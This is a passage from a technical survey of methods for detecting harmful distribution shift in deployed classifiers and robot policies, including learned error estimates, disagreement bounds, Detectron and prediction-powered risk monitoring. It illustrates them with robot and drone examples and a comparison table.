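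A correct assumption may still not be enough in practice. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. For a robot that uses camera images, the number of possible inputs is enormous.

The result of Garg and colleagues applies to methods that have to work for every classifier, so it doesn't rule out a monitor for one policy, which needs only that policy's average performance. For example, if the café robot gripped every mug firmly enough for a full one, it wouldn't matter which column was true.

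Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that sets its threshold and predicts the error rate as the later RoboART does, but uses a classifier's confidence instead of distances between embeddings. On most of the image and text datasets, the predictions were off by less than six percentage points on average. When the new images contained unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, they were off by 7 to 18 points on average. The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same after the shift, but unfamiliar subtypes seem to weaken it.

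### Tracking a learned estimate of the error

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces outcomes with a second model, trained on old labelled data to estimate the first model's error on each input. The estimates can be rough. The method uses labelled data to find a cut-off on the estimated error above which most inputs have large true errors. After deployment, it uses a confidence sequence to track the share of inputs above the cut-off.

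The method relies on a simple inequality:

share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

Without outcomes, the monitor can measure the share of inputs it flags but not the share it flags by mistake, so it uses the old data's value for the latter. This requires assuming that mistaken flags, or false discoveries, make up no larger a share of all inputs than they did in the old data.

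Suppose a robot failed in 10% of its old episodes, and the estimator flagged all of those and another 2% by mistake. In a new building, it flags 30%. The assumption limits mistaken flags to 2% of the new episodes, so the robot must fail in at least 28%. But if new wallpaper confuses the estimator, it could be flagging 20% of the episodes by mistake, and the failure rate could still be 10%. The assumption therefore rules out the case that causes the most trouble for novelty detectors, in which a harmless change leads to more false alarms.

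In the paper's experiments, the assumption held about half the time, both for artificial shifts in tables of data such as house prices and for natural differences between US states and years in census data. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. These failures are less serious than they sound, because random variation alone would push the measured share of false discoveries up about half the time even if the true share hadn't changed. An operator who knew the size of the excess could subtract it and keep the guarantee, but measuring it requires outcomes.

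With the artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. With the census data, it detected 48%, and 2% of its alarms were false. The artificial shifts may have been easier to detect because the error estimator could learn in advance where the first model was weak. The experimenters made these shifts by removing most examples of a subgroup from the first model's training data and bringing them back after deployment, but they seem to have left that subgroup in the error estimator's training data.

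A robot's error estimator could have the same advantage. If the arm had often failed with heavy pans, the estimator could raise an alarm when they became more common. It would not have this advantage with a new kind of failure.

These detection rates come from the more sensitive of the paper's two tests, which counts only the large errors that the estimator catches. Suppose 14% of inputs have large errors both before and after a change, but the estimator catches the errors on only 10% of inputs before the change and on all 14% after. The test could then raise an alarm even though large errors are no more common. The stricter test uses all the large errors in the old data as its baseline. It raised fewer false alarms but missed many more harmful shifts.

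A 2025 method by Schirmer and colleagues relaxes the assumption. False discoveries may increase by up to the share of large errors that the estimator misses. For example, if false discoveries rise from 2% to 6% of episodes while the estimator misses failures in another 5%, the lower bound is still correct. Checking this condition also requires observing outcomes.

### The worst labels that fit the past

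Instead of estimating the new error rate, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate how high it could plausibly be. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the first one on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the critic's answers were the true labels, the first classifier would have done well before the change and badly after it. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the real labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

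new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs) + √[(n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new)],

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new examples.

Suppose a classifier was wrong on 10% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 25% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 32%. With 5,000 old examples, 1,000 new ones and δ = 0.01, the last term adds about 6 points, for a bound of 38%. With only 50 new examples, the last term rises to 22 points.

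The assumption is plausible because the critic's answers can be chosen to make the classifier look bad, whereas the real labels don't depend on the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg also restrict the critic to simple functions of the classifier's features or outputs. This excludes far-fetched cases such as the arm dropping every mug with an even weight, but it means that the classifier could do worse on the real labels than on any answers the critic can represent. The assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling term, so the main evidence for it is how often the bound has held.

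On 11 image datasets, with ordinary training methods, the tighter version of the bound held for 99% of shifts and the looser version for all of them. The confidence method of Garg and colleagues predicted an error rate at least as high as the real one for only 30% of shifts. But the tighter bound was less precise, off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the confidence method.

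The tighter version held for only 75% of shifts when the classifier had been trained to make old and new inputs look alike in its features. The critic can disagree more on the new inputs only if they differ from the old ones, and this training removes those differences. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a counterexample showing that matched features and low error on old data don't guarantee success on new data.

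The assumption is false in the extreme case, where wind makes the drone crash more often without changing the distribution of its images. Every critic then disagrees equally often in still air and in wind, so the bound stays close to the old failure rate.

The critic can also fall short because of its training loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the usual losses can produce the wrong critic when there are more than two classes. An ideal critic disagrees on any input that is more common in the new data than in the old. With ten classes and Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, even a perfectly trained critic can agree on inputs that are up to 1.8 times as common in the new data. The critic then disagrees too little, so the bound is too low.

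Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the first classifier's answer. This loss produced the most disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. However, with either loss, the bounds still failed more often than they should have when the allowed chance of error was very low.

### Clearing a change or raising an alarm

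Since the disagreement bound is an upper limit, a low value suggests that a change is harmless, but a high value doesn't show that it is harmful. Detectron, an earlier method by Ginsberg and colleagues, nevertheless raises an alarm when critics trained on the new data disagree with the original classifier more than they would on unchanged data.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* gives an example in which Detectron raises a false alarm. The inputs shift to one side, but a perfect classifier still classifies them correctly. A critic's decision boundary can cut through the new inputs without changing its predictions on the old ones. The critic then often disagrees with the classifier, and this disagreement triggers the alarm.

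The paper also compares the two methods on health survey data. Detectron caught 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The learned error estimate caught 40% to 74%, depending on the amount of data, and at most 4% of its alarms were false. Even before the data changed, Detectron raised alarms in 66% of batches of 100 inputs and 88% of batches of 1,000. A properly calibrated test should rarely do that, so the comparison's setup may be partly responsible.

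A better loss helps Detectron distinguish shifted from unshifted data. On heart disease records with five levels of severity, Marchant and colleagues' loss raised Detectron's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 with only ten new patients. This doesn't show whether Detectron would also raise fewer alarms about harmless shifts.

All these experiments use classifiers or similar prediction models. Disagreement between two robot policies is harder to interpret, as with VFD, because two different grasps might both work. An engineer could instead look for the most pessimistic failure predictor that still fits the robot's past outcomes. If even that predictor predicted few failures in a new building, the building would probably be safe, provided that the building's dangers show up in the robot's inputs.

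### Correcting predictions with a few outcomes

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids assumptions about the quality of the predictor but needs some outcomes from the new conditions. Suppose a robot has completed many runs in a new building, and a failure predictor has examined them all. An engineer also watches a random selection of the runs and records the outcomes. In the unwatched runs, the average predicted failure rate is 0.22. In the watched runs, it is 0.20, but the robot failed in 0.35 of them. The predictor was 0.15 too low, so the corrected estimate is

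0.22 + (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.37.

The watched and unwatched runs come from the same distribution, so the average prediction should be about the same in both groups. The two predicted rates therefore cancel on average, leaving the true failure rate. Even a terrible predictor doesn't bias the estimate. If it had predicted failure rates of 0.62 for the unwatched runs and 0.60 for the watched ones, the estimate would still be 0.37.

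The watched runs must come from the new building. If the engineer had watched runs only in the old building, where the predictions were correct, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.22. The runs must also be chosen at random. If staff mostly recorded runs that ended with broken crockery, the estimate would be too high.

A good predictor makes the estimate more precise. PPRM multiplies both predicted rates by a weight η, which is set using earlier data. With η = 0, the predictions have no effect and the estimate is the observed rate of 0.35. Suppose 40 runs are watched and 600 are not, and the true failure rate is 35%. The predictor flags 20% of runs, and 80% of those fail. The best weight is then about 0.53, and the 40 watched runs give as precise an estimate as about 50 would without the predictor. For a drone whose predictor could not detect the wind that caused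 its crashes, the best weight would be zero.

The improvement was also modest in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a monitor with a lower allowance would have taken longer.

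PPRM saves people the work of judging outcomes, but the failures still happen. In the example, the 640 runs would include about 224 failures, most of them unwatched. If the robot can measure its own cost after every episode, as Farid and colleagues assume, PPRM adds little. It is more useful for a fleet of robots whose results a person has to judge from video.

### No failures anywhere, or none in the new conditions?

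A monitor that "needs no failures" may only need none from the new conditions. The SAFE detector, for example, learns from hundreds of failures elsewhere. FAIL-Detect and FIPER need no failures at all, but they still use some outcomes, because someone has to confirm that their training runs were successful. The table sorts the main methods by the outcomes they need.

| Method | Outcomes from earlier conditions | Outcomes from the new conditions | Assumption in place of missing outcomes |
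|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-based and sequential cost tests | Successes and failures | Every episode tested | None about the type of change |
| PPRM | Successes and failures | A random sample | None about the predictor |
| Learned error estimate | Successes and failures | None | False discoveries don't increase |
| Disagreement bound | Correct and wrong answers | None | Real labels are no worse than the critic's |
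| Failure predictors such as SAFE | Successes and failures | None | New failures resemble old ones |
| Value-based monitors | Rewards or task progress | None | The value estimates stay accurate |
| RoboART | The usual success rate | None | The share of unusual images matches the failure rate |
| Success-only monitors, including STAC and VFD | Successes | None | Failures score high and harmless changes don't |
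| Plain novelty detectors | None | None | Unfamiliar inputs are harmful |

Only the methods in the first two rows can confirm harm without an assumption about how the new inputs relate to outcomes, and both work only after the robot has run in the new conditions. The other methods can raise an alarm before the robot has failed in those conditions, but their alarms are only as reliable as the assumptions listed in the last column.

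The earlier failures can come from a different robot. If one arm drops a 900-gram mug, the force reading and the outcome can help protect every other arm with the same gripper and a wrist sensor. Simulated drops could also help if the simulator models friction well enough. But if a drone has only a depth camera, even thousands of recorded crashes in the wind would not help a monitor tell a windy day from a calm one before take-off.
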